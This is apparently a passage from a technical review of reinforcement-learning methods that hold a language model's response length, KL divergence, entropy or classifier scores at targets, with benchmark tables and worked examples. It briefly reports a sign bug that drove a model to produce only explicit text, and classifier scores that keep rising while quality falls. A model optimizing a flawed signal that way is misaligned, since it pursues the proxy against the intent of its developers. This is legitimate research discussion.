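Liu and colleagues prove that clipping the cost loses at most $B/L_{\max}$ in reward compared with the best policy that meets the budget. For the same budget and cap, the bound is 0.5. If the best such policy solved half of the problems, training could produce a policy that solves none and still satisfy the bound. They call the bound conservative and note that it becomes useful when the cap is much larger than the budget. However, a larger cap lowers the ceiling on the multiplier. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the bound improves to 0.0625, but the multiplier cannot exceed 0.067, which may be too low to enforce the budget.

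The convergence proof assumes that the ceiling is high enough, that every policy update finds the exact optimum, and that average length falls continuously as the multiplier rises. Without a KL term, length can jump instead, as in the earlier example.

An intermediate step of the proof gives a bound that is more useful in practice. The reward lost to clipping is at most the final multiplier times the best policy's average excess over the budget, expressed as a fraction of the budget. With these settings, that average excess is at most 0.5. A developer can read the multiplier from the training log, and if it settles at 0.05, clipping loses at most 0.025 in reward.

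### Accuracy and length against other methods

Liu and colleagues compared LACONIC with several other ways to shorten reasoning. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to follow a length given in the prompt, either exactly (L1-Exact) or as a maximum (L1-Max). ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a token limit during training and lowers the limit in stages. A third baseline, by Arora and Zanette, uses a fixed penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes this penalty as applying only to correct answers, based on their length relative to other correct answers to the same prompt.

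The table gives accuracy and average length over four mathematics benchmarks. LACONIC's budget was 2,000 tokens for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 1,500 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model DeepScaleR was made from.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens | 46.7%, 9,940 tokens |
| GRPO | 48.4%, 3,484 | 44.5%, 4,892 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6%, 3,904 | – |
| L1-Max | 45.4%, 2,231 | – |
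| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2%, 3,277 | 43.6%, 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7%, 2,819 | 43.9%, 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3%, 2,462 | 44.6%, 2,914 |

LACONIC had the highest accuracy of the trained models in both columns, but it led ThinkPrune by less than one point in each, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, also shortened answers by 33% and 51%. Training capped responses at 4,000 tokens, and a reasoning model that gets cut off usually hasn't given its answer yet, so much of the shortening comes from the cap.

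On Qwen3-8B, LACONIC with a budget of 1,000 tokens was 2.8 points less accurate than GRPO (52.2% against 55.0%) but used 46% fewer tokens. On three tests outside mathematics, the LACONIC version of DeepScaleR scored 0.6 points lower than GRPO and used 44% fewer tokens.

A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the multiplier. Liu and colleagues replaced the learned multiplier with a constant, keeping the clipped cost and a budget of 1,000 tokens.

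| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Learned | 47.1% | 1,643 |

At nearly the same length, the learned multiplier was 5.5 points more accurate than the constant 0.05. This is the best evidence in LACONIC for learning the weight, although a sweep of three constants is coarse. Oddly, a weight of 0.001 lost 1.6 points and saved only 88 tokens. The cause may be noise, or the cancellation in uniform groups, where even a tiny constant has its full effect. Unlike a positive constant, a learned multiplier can fall to exactly zero, and training is then ordinary GRPO.

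LACONIC was not sensitive to the dual step size. Values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. This is more encouraging than OmniSafe's warning, but these runs also capped the multiplier at a low value, 0.15 or 0.3, which limited how far a large step could move it.

### LEASH's test of constant and learned weights

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same multiplier update and the same one-sided cost. Li, Ma and colleagues trained each model once with a learned multiplier and once with a constant one, in otherwise identical setups without a KL term. The table gives accuracy and average length on four mathematics competitions and on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test general knowledge and reasoning.

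| Model and target | Weight | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Constant | 31.5%, 6,635 | 20.8%, 3,499 |
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Learned | 33.9%, 5,873 | 21.2%, 3,064 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | Constant | 73.5%, 15,953 | 71.2%, 5,742 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | Learned | 74.6%, 14,428 | 70.4%, 5,541 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | Constant | 69.9%, 12,072 | 67.5%, 4,910 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | Learned | 70.1%, 12,042 | 69.3%, 4,854 |

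On the 1.5B model, the learned multiplier gave answers that were both shorter and more accurate. On the 4B model with a target of 8,000 tokens, the two were practically equal in mathematics. With a target of 12,000, the constant did better on the general tests. (The text of *LEASH* credits the learned version with the constant's figures there, a gain of 1.3 points with 16.9% fewer tokens.)

The constants were 0.1 for the small model and 0.2 for the larger one, the same values at which the learned multipliers started. Li and colleagues report no sweep over constants and no repeated runs with different seeds. They sampled 32 answers per problem, which reduces the noise in measuring each model but doesn't measure how much two training runs would differ. The learned run with the 8,000-token target also used a dual step size ten times larger than the others, so the learned version may have had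 some tuning. These results show that a learned multiplier can do better than an untuned constant, but not that it beats a well-chosen one.

LEASH also clips the combined reward to the range from −1 to 1. Correct answers start at 1 and wrong ones at −1, so a length penalty would take a wrong answer below −1, and clipping returns it to −1. Wrong answers therefore carry no length penalty, but the multiplier update still counts their tokens. If overlong wrong answers push the average above the target, the multiplier rises and shortens only the correct ones. Clipping does have one advantage. Without it, groups of wrong answers would push length down whatever the multiplier's value.

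### Lengths at evaluation

With both methods, the average length reportedly met the target during training, but it was usually well above the target on test problems. The table shows LACONIC on DeepScaleR-1.5B at four budgets, with the shortest and the longest of its four benchmarks.

| Budget | Average at evaluation | MATH | AIME 2024 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 50.3% |
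| 1,750 | 2,410 | 1,516 | 3,803 | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 1,353 | 3,458 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 1,049 | 2,665 | 47.1% |

Tighter budgets gave shorter answers, so the budget works as a control, but the average length exceeded the budget by 23% to 64%. One reason is that the average gives the AIME competition as much weight as the easier MATH benchmark, whereas the multiplier was adjusted using only the training set's mix of problems.

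The response cap is probably the larger reason that responses exceeded the budget at evaluation. Training cut responses off at 4,000 tokens, while evaluation allowed 32,000. Suppose 10% of a model's answers would run to 20,000 tokens and the rest average 1,778. The mean would be about 2,000 in training, where the long answers count as 4,000 each, and about 3,600 at evaluation. The other models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose answers were already short, averaged 566 tokens with a budget of 550. DeepSeek-1.5B, which wrote almost 10,000 tokens before training, averaged 2,914 with a budget of 1,500.

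In LEASH, a cap can't explain the gap between training and evaluation lengths, because both allowed about 32,000 tokens. During training with the 4,000-token target, the average response fell from around 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, but the trained model averaged 5,873 on the mathematics competitions. The competition problems were harder, since before training the model wrote 15,727 tokens on them, about 1.7 times as many as on the training problems. After training, the ratio rose to 2.9. Difficulty therefore accounts for part of the gap, but the increase in the ratio suggests that the reduction in length carried over less well to harder problems.

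The training average of 2,000 tokens also missed the target, at half of the intended 4,000. The multiplier rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, when nearly every response was under 4,000 tokens. Because lengths vary a lot, the mean has to be far below 4,000 for nearly every response to stay under it. Only a negative multiplier could then have raised the mean, and LEASH doesn't allow one.

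### PALU's accuracy floor

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, reverse the roles of length and accuracy. Their method, PALU, minimizes each question's token budget while requiring an expected reward of at least 0.8. The Lagrangian for one question is

$$L+m\,\big(0.8-R\big)$$

where $L$ is now the question's budget and $R$ the share of correct answers within it. The multiplier rises when the model gets the question wrong too often, which calls for a longer budget.

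In practice, Gao and colleagues replace the multiplier with a two-position switch. If at least 80% of the previous epoch's answers to a question were correct, the budget shrinks by the gap between the longest correct answer and a lower quantile, such as the median. Otherwise it returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens. For example, suppose the model got seven of eight answers right under a budget of 3,200 tokens, and the longest correct answer had 3,000 tokens and the median 2,000. The next budget is 2,200. If only six of eight are correct next time, the budget returns to 16,000. Gao and colleagues argue that a continuously changing multiplier would need careful tuning and a long run. The switch avoids both, but it could make a question's budget swing back and forth, a risk they acknowledge for cases where correct answers all have similar lengths.

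Across five benchmarks, PALU raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 48.6% to 56.2% and cut the average answer length from 10,280 tokens to 3,537. L1-Max reached 48.5% with 3,215 tokens, and ThinkPrune reached 51.2% with 4,877. The comparison doesn't include a plain GRPO run with the same data and number of steps, so ordinary training on mathematics may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

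The baselines' results also vary between papers. ThinkPrune lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in the LACONIC comparison on this base model and by 1.7 points in the LEASH comparison, but raised it by 2.6 points here. The three papers used different versions of ThinkPrune and different benchmarks. Each presents its own method as the best trade-off, so small leads deserve little weight.

PALU shortens answers for as long as accuracy allows, rather than holding length at a set value, and keeps the full 16,000-token limit for questions the model can't yet solve. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also uses a hard limit and no penalty. In one setup, the model must solve three problems within a shared limit of 5,120 tokens, so a long solution to the first leaves fewer tokens for the others.

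### One multiplier for every prompt

LACONIC and LEASH apply a single multiplier to all prompts. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that this sets the same trade-off between accuracy and length for every prompt, although some responses can be shortened without harm and others can't. They trained a 4-billion-parameter video model in three ways: with a LEASH-style multiplier, with the best fixed weights they had found, and with their own method, GRAB, which computes new weights for each group of responses.

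The learned multiplier used 12% to 40% fewer tokens than the fixed weights, but it was less accurate on eight of nine measures and tied on the ninth. On one set of video-search tasks, it found the right segment 40.2% of the time with 556 tokens, while the fixed weights found it 42.9% of the time with 931. The response lengths differ too much to say which of the two methods is better. GRAB was more accurate than the learned multiplier on all nine measures at about the same length. These figures are averages over three seeds.

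In theory, though, using the same multiplier for every input is exactly right for a budget on average token use. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that once the multiplier is fixed, the shared budget splits into a separate choice for each input, which is to pick the amount of computation that maximizes accuracy minus the multiplier times the computation used. Hard inputs still get more tokens because extra tokens improve accuracy more there. GRAB's advantage must then come from the training process, for example from combining rewards more sensibly within each group, and not from a better optimum for the average budget.

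Separate multipliers make sense when there are separate constraints. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose prompts state a budget in tokens, tool calls or turns. With a single constraint pooled across budgets, an agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by using less of generous ones. They therefore learned a separate multiplier for each training budget. Each multiplier rises when too many attempts exceed its budget.

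Several objectives were compared on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each was measured by how far its rate of success within the token budget fell below that of the best method.

| Penalty for overspending | Average shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed, proportional to the excess | 14.0 |
| Learned, the same for any excess | 7.5 |
| Both together | 2.9 |
| Fixed, no reward for any attempt over budget | 3.3 |

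The learned penalty did poorly alone because it depends only on whether an attempt exceeds the budget. If every attempt in a group does, they all lose the same amount and the penalty cancels, however large the multiplier is. This is common early in training on tight budgets. The proportional term still favors the attempts that exceed the budget least. But the simplest fixed rule came within half a point of the combination, and most of the comparisons used a single seed. Lamb and colleagues also cap the multipliers so that a successful attempt over budget never scores below a failed one within it, and they note that the cap removes any guarantee of reaching the permitted rate.

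Other methods adapt to each prompt without learning a multiplier. *SmartThinker* (2026) calculates how large the length coefficient can be in each group before a correct answer gets a negative advantage. By its formula, this limit is zero when every answer is correct. *The Halt Vector* (2026) sets each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of its correct answers' lengths. In the recorded data, this gave about half of the problems a useful training signal. In training, the best version cut length by 4.5% with 83.0% accuracy, while a single global penalty cut it by 5.9% with 80.3% accuracy.

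### Methods that also lift short answers

LACONIC's budget is an upper limit, so it does not stop answers from shrinking when the reward favors brevity. A reference length that moves with the policy doesn't prevent this either. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the average length of a prompt's better answers as its reference and gives extra weight to good answers shorter than that. As these shorter answers become more common, the reference falls too, so the pressure to shorten need not stop at any particular length.

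Several recent methods do correct length in both directions, all with fixed rules. *LARFT* (2026) trains models to write a number of words stated in the prompt. Its reward is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|L-c|}{c}\right)$$

for a requested length $c$, which is nearly the same function as Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) allows a band around the length of a real person's reply and penalizes answers outside it, with weights of 0.40 or 0.45 on the short side and 0.15 or 0.20 on the long side. *BalCapRL* instead sets the language-quality part of an image caption's reward to zero outside a band. It avoids a direct penalty because that could pull captions to the reference length too early and limit exploration.

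L1-Exact sets an exact length target for every response. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its answers averaged between 3,734 and 4,138 tokens on all four benchmarks, while the untrained model's averages ranged from 3,019 to 8,140. It lengthened answers on MATH, which no one-sided method is designed to do, but it removed most of the difference in length between answers to easy and hard problems, and average accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

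None of the methods above is two-sided and also learns its weights. A signed multiplier on the linear cost would be the obvious way to do both, but reward and length would probably have to be standardized separately, because a similar setup made answers collapse in LACONIC. A more cautious design would keep the user simulators' band and replace the two fixed weights with two learned multipliers, one that rises when answers are too long on average and one that rises when they are too short. Answers inside the band would incur no penalty, as in LACONIC, but answers below it would.

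## KL divergence and entropy held at set values

Researchers held KL divergence and entropy at chosen values during policy training before they tried learned multipliers on response length. Entropy here measures how random the policy's next-token choices are. Like KL divergence, it describes the probability distribution, so a reader can't see it in a single answer. But some of these methods correct errors in both directions with a weight that adjusts during training, which none of the length methods above does.

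### The adaptive KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue or summarize text in ways that people preferred, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose the divergence and let $\beta$ adjust to reach it. With $D$ as the measured divergence and $D^*$ as the target, each update is

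$$e=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D-D^*}{D^*},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the policy has reached 9 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% to 0.102. At 6.3 nats the relative error is 0.05, so $\beta$ would rise by only 0.5%.

The clip matters most at the start, when the policy still equals the reference policy and the relative error is −1. If the divergence stayed near zero for 50 updates, $\beta$ would fall to 36% of its starting value. Without the clip, $\beta$ would fall to 0.5%, and the divergence would probably rise far above the target before $\beta$ recovered.

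An ordinary Lagrangian step for this constraint would add $\eta\,(D-D^*)$ to $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues' rule multiplies $\beta$ instead, which is nearly the same as adding to its logarithm, so the size of each step scales with $\beta$. If the rewards, and therefore the right $\beta$, were ten times larger, the multiplicative rule could reach that $\beta$ in about 116 updates with its settings unchanged, whereas an additive rule would need a larger step size to behave the same way. Because $\beta$ keeps every past change, its logarithm sums past errors, as an ordinary multiplier does, and $\beta$ can overshoot for the same reason, even though Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller.

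Multiplication also keeps $\beta$ positive. This works for KL divergence because the reward normally moves the policy away from the reference, so a weaker penalty is enough to let the divergence rise. A length target needs a multiplier that can be positive or negative, which this rule cannot provide.

A developer who uses a fixed KL weight has to search for a good value. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings at KL weights of 0 and 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. With the adaptive rule, the developer chooses a KL target instead, which still takes some judgement. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of 24 tokens.

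### Why a KL target does not hold length

A KL target limits the total change in the policy, and the reward determines which changes make up that total. In the 200-token example, a shift of $y$ tokens in mean length adds $y^2/5000$ nats, so a shift of 50 tokens uses 0.5 nats, or 8% of a 6-nat target. If only the mean length changed, 6 nats would allow a shift of 173 tokens. A target of 0.02 nats would keep the mean within 10 tokens but would also allow almost no improvement in the reward.

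A visible change in a model's output can require little KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models show. Training on 60,000 human labels raised the share of Reddit summaries that began with the post's first three words from 1.3% to 28.3%. For news articles, the share rose from 10.4% to 77.6%. By the definition of KL divergence, changes of this size require at least 0.64 nats for Reddit and 1.25 nats for news. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. These runs used fixed KL weights of 0.03 and 0.1, so they don't test the adaptive rule, but a target of 6 or 10 nats would allow the same change.

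In a more drastic example, a bug in their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training sought the lowest human ratings while still keeping the text close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The penalty kept its English fluent but did not keep the content from changing.

A developer can also hold length at a target by giving it a separate multiplier. In the 200-token example, an adaptive $\beta$ would not affect that multiplier as long as the target is the reference policy's mean. With a target of 150 tokens, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the right multiplier from 0.004 to 0.006, and adjusting either one would require changing the other. Other methods make KL divergence the objective and turn reward scores into constraints.

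### A learned temperature for entropy

Entropy became a constraint in robotics, where random actions help a robot find better behavior. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, maximizes reward plus entropy times a weight called the temperature. The best temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the robot improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore required the average entropy $H$ to be at least a chosen value $H^*$ and treated the temperature $T$ as the multiplier:

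$$T\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;T+\eta\,(H^*-H)\big)$$

"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" updates the multiplier with an ordinary additive step. It sets a lower limit on the policy's entropy but no upper limit, because the policy that earns the most reward in a fully observed problem is deterministic. Maximizing reward therefore drives entropy down to the lower limit, which works as a target. The limit applies only to the average entropy over situations, so the robot can act more randomly where the best action is unclear.

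Haarnoja and colleagues compared the learned temperature with a fixed temperature tuned separately for each simulated control task. The learned version worked well on every task, and they concluded that it largely removed the need for tuning. The theory requires solving the policy problem fully before each temperature update, but they took a single gradient step instead.

### Why a fixed entropy bonus fails in reasoning models

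Language models usually lose entropy during RL. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the relation between a token's advantage and its probability. Making a likely token more likely lowers entropy, while making an unlikely one more likely raises it. A pretrained model's likely answers are often the right ones, so entropy tends to fall. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a 4-billion-parameter model, responses with positive advantages were consistently more probable than those with negative ones, which explains why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero.

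Rounding in software can add to the drift. Common training libraries round log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing the ratio that PPO and GRPO clip. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, biases this ratio upward. Increases in a token's probability are then clipped too early and decreases too late, which lowers entropy. Keeping the log-probabilities in full precision removes the bias, and a developer should probably check for this bias before adding a controller.

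A constant entropy bonus does not control entropy reliably in language models. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025), GRPO with a constant bonus kept entropy steady at first, but after about 200 steps entropy fluctuated wildly and test scores stopped improving. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger bonuses helped on hard mathematics problems but hurt on easy ones. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy fell suddenly on both and answers became much longer. Entropy in language models can therefore be too high as well as too low, so soft actor-critic's one-sided limit is not enough.

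Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods with adaptive controllers. One changes the advantages. The other moves the clipping thresholds to keep entropy near a target, automating the adjustment that Mistral made by hand for *Magistral*.

### EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, a method from Tencent, control entropy without a bonus. They multiply the loss on tokens with positive advantages by $1+\alpha$ and the loss on tokens with negative advantages by $1-\alpha$. Positive samples lower entropy and negative ones raise it, so a positive $\alpha$ brings entropy down and a negative one brings it up. A proportional-integral rule sets it:

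$$\alpha_t=K_P\,(H_t-H^*)+K_I\sum_{k<t}(H_k-H^*)$$

The entropy target was 0.1, with $K_P=1$ and $K_I=0.01$. If entropy is now 0.05 and past errors sum to −2, then $\alpha=-0.05-0.02=-0.07$. Positive samples get a weight of 0.93 and negative samples get 1.07.

In practice, they reweight only tokens that the policy gives a probability above 95%. These tokens had more effect on entropy in their tests, and reweighting unlikely tokens can destabilize training.

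Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control alone leaves a lasting error in off-policy training, where the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. This mismatch pushes entropy steadily in one direction. Suppose cancelling the push takes $\alpha=-0.07$. With $K_I=0$ and $K_P=1$, the rule produces that value only while entropy is 0.07 below the target, so entropy settles at 0.03 instead of 0.1. With the integral term, past errors add up to −7, which is enough to supply the −0.07 by itself, so the current error can go to zero.

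They also prove that proportional control is enough in on-policy training, where every update uses fresh responses. The proof assumes that entropy, once at the target, would stay there without control. But in their on-policy runs without control, entropy kept falling, so proportional control would probably leave it off target there too.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. AEC is an earlier method with an adaptive entropy coefficient. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct.

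| Training | Method | Average accuracy | Solved in any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy | AEC | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | GRPO | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC | 54.7% | 73.2% |

In on-policy training, GRPO's entropy dropped sharply after 1,000 steps. AEC kept entropy above the target, and entropy rose uncontrollably under three methods designed for off-policy training. Only EntroPIC held it at the target of 0.1. In off-policy training, the proportional version of EntroPIC drifted away from the target but the full version did not, as expected from the theorem.

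This is good evidence that a proportional-integral rule can keep a property of a language model's policy near a target through a long run, correcting it both upward and downward. It is weaker evidence about whether the controller itself improved accuracy, because no other method held entropy at the same level. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone still has to choose the target by hand for each model and task.

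### Bounded coefficients and relative targets

Shen's method, AEnt, keeps the entropy bonus but measures entropy only over the more probable tokens. A language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or more, and an ordinary bonus makes even nonsensical ones more likely. AEnt raises the bonus coefficient when the measured entropy falls below a band, lowers it when the entropy exceeds the band, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In one experiment, AEnt left out the least probable third of tokens, the band ran from 0.15 to 0.24, and the coefficient started at 0.002 and had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009.

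In Shen's direct comparison, the adaptive coefficient did not improve test scores over a constant one, but it prevented entropy from rising sharply partway through training. In this run, controlling entropy also stopped repetitive reasoning from driving up response length, which is a text attribute.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AER, sets its target relative to the entropy measured at the first training step, because that value varies widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. The default target is 40% of this initial entropy. At each step, the coefficient rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above, whatever the size of the error. Because the change is fixed, the coefficient never quite settles, and if the right value were 0.002, it would keep jumping past it.

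AER also gives a larger bonus to prompts that the model rarely solves. On an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 46.0% over four benchmarks with plain GRPO and 48.8% with a tuned fixed bonus. Adapting the coefficient alone gave 53.5%, weighting a fixed bonus by difficulty gave 53.7%, and doing both gave 55.4%, so each change helped on its own. Zhang and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint by its score on one of the four benchmarks, which may inflate all the figures.

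Their sweep of entropy targets comes closest to the nuisance-attribute case. With the target at 100% of initial entropy, which aims to keep entropy where it started, average accuracy was 54.1%, only 1.3 points below the best setting and 8 points above plain GRPO. Average accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.4% for targets from 20% to 120% of initial entropy.

Li and colleagues argue that a target that declines slowly and linearly works best, rather than a constant one. Their method, Entrocraft, filters the training data, dropping responses with positive advantages when entropy is too low and those with negative advantages when it is too high. Researchers disagree about the target because entropy is a means of finding better answers, so its best value is whatever improves accuracy. For a nuisance attribute, the developer wants the value itself to stay constant.

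### What carries over to text attributes

Entropy is easier to measure than most text attributes because every token provides a reading. EntroPIC samples 4,096 responses per step, which would give about two million readings at 500 tokens each. Length and formatting provide only one number per response, so a controller for them has to work with noisier averages or larger batches.

Entropy is easier to change than length. Giving successful responses more weight lowers entropy in nearly every run, but it can make answers longer in one run and shorter in another. Controlling entropy doesn't determine length. AEnt's answers were slightly longer than GRPO's, while Zhang and colleagues report shorter answers than their baseline despite higher entropy.

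Average entropy also doesn't fully capture diversity. A policy could vary its wording more and its approach to problems less without changing the average. Still, AER raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts from 66.0% to 76.0%, so some of the entropy it preserved probably reflected differences between solutions.

EntroPIC's correction multiplies advantages after GRPO has standardized them, so standardization cannot cancel it as it can cancel a length penalty inside the reward. Li and colleagues' filter could also control length if it selected responses by both success and length. When answers are too long, it would keep successful responses that are shorter than average and failed ones that are longer, and it would do the reverse when answers are too short. Training on either kind of response would move length toward the target without a learned penalty weight, but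 the filter would discard much of each batch. None of these papers reports a test of this approach.

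## Attributes scored by classifiers and reward models

A program can count tokens and compute entropy directly from the policy's probabilities. For sentiment, politeness or harmfulness, a second model, usually a classifier or a reward model, has to score each response. Its score replaces the token count in the constraint, and the multiplier works as before. But the constraint now applies to that score, which can be wrong.

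### Where a score stops tracking quality

In the closest precedent for holding text attributes at two-sided targets, Moskovitz and colleagues kept GPT-2's METEOR and intent scores at fixed values. The model read five lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and wrote the next one. Its intent score was 1 if a classifier put its line in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", as the human's line, and 0 otherwise.

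They set targets because both scores are useful only up to a point. To approximate quality, they averaged six automatic metrics. Three compare the wording with the human reply, and they classed the other three as measures of diversity. They then trained GPT-2 with PPO on one score at a time, without a KL penalty. This average rose at first and then fell while the score kept climbing. They call the score at which the average peaked a proxy point.

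The intent and METEOR scores are correlated, so the best pair of targets differs from the values at which quality peaks for each score separately. A surface fitted to predict quality from both scores peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. Training toward this pair gave better results than training toward the separate peaks.

### How the equality version works

The equality version, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the pretrained model while holding both scores at their targets. Each score has a learned number $\xi_i$, and its multiplier is $\tanh\xi_i$. A positive multiplier rewards the score here, which is the opposite of the convention used for length. The combined advantage is

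$$A=\big(2-\tanh\xi_1-\tanh\xi_2\big)A_{\mathrm{KL}}+\tanh\xi_1\,A_1+\tanh\xi_2\,A_2$$

where $A_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the advantage for staying close to the pretrained model. If both multipliers are 0.5, closeness has a weight of 1 and each score a weight of 0.5. If the intent score overshoots and its multiplier falls to −0.5, training pushes that score down, and the weight on closeness rises to 2. If both multipliers approach 1, closeness loses nearly all its weight.

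The tanh makes the multipliers slow to reverse because its slope shrinks both the gradient step in $\xi$ and the effect of that step on the multiplier. At $\xi=2$, the multiplier is 0.96, and a given error moves it at only 0.5% of the speed it would near zero. Moskovitz and colleagues noticed that multipliers could stay high for too long after a score had reached its target, so they kept the optimizer's momentum low to reduce the delay.

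### Which versions did best

They compared five ways of using the two scores.

| Method | What it maximizes | Constraint on both scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores with fixed weights | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the targets, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the pretrained model | At least the target |
| All-PPO | Scores with fixed weights | At most the target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the pretrained model | Equal to the target |

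Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. In runs three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. PPO's fixed weights suited the original training length, whereas ξ-PPO's multipliers could keep adjusting.

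However, neither baseline is a good test of fixed penalties. PPO had no information about the targets, and PPO-SAT, as written, penalizes the squared distance between each response's score and the target. With an intent target of 0.48, a reply that matches the human's intent receives a penalty of 0.27, and one that does not match receives 0.23. The penalty therefore discourages matching even when the average score is below the target. Penalizing the average score's distance from the target would have been a fairer comparison.

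Lowering the targets by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% made training give no weight to closeness to the pretrained model and push the scores past the point where they were useful. This is the expected result of the combined advantage when both multipliers approach 1.

All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained versions, and its multipliers and scores swung widely in the single run that Moskovitz and colleagues show. This failure is relevant to nuisance attributes because All-PPO is the only constrained version whose objective pushes the scores past their limits. In ξ-PPO, the objective pulls the policy back toward the pretrained model. ξ-PPO's success shows that signed multipliers can move two scores to new values and keep them there, but not that they can hold an attribute still while an unrelated reward rises. All-PPO is an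 extreme case because its reward consists of the same two scores that it constrains. A chat assistant's reward would usually depend only partly on an attribute such as politeness.

### Searching for targets during training

Finding the proxy points took ten runs before the constrained run could start. To avoid this, Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the targets within a single run. They use the Nelder-Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients. With two scores, the method keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and the six metrics then measure the quality of its replies. The method reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two to get the next pair to try. If the worst pair is (0.45, 0.15) and the others are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), the next pair is (0.45, 0.23). Depending on the result, the triangle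 stretches in that direction or contracts.

This run reached strong final quality in 256,000 training steps, while ξ-PPO needed about 1.4 million, including the ten preliminary runs. Some searches ended at the best pair the fitted surface predicted, but at least one stopped at a lower peak. The researchers warn that few pairs of targets were achievable, so the starting triangle may already have contained a good pair.

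The experiment's main weakness is its measure of quality. The six metrics were chosen because the quality they measure falls when training pushes either score too far, and the paper says they are not meant to model human preferences. One of the three diversity metrics is the length of the longest reply, so the quality score partly rewards length. The experiment also used GPT-2, a model from 2019, whose replies were poor under every method. For example, when one speaker says that he really wanted to get into NYU, the ξ-PPO model answers "What did you do?"

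A developer who takes the target from the reference policy doesn't need to search for one. Searching is useful when nobody knows how much of an attribute is best, but it requires a reliable measure of quality, which for a chat assistant would probably mean repeated human ratings during training.

### A test with a larger model

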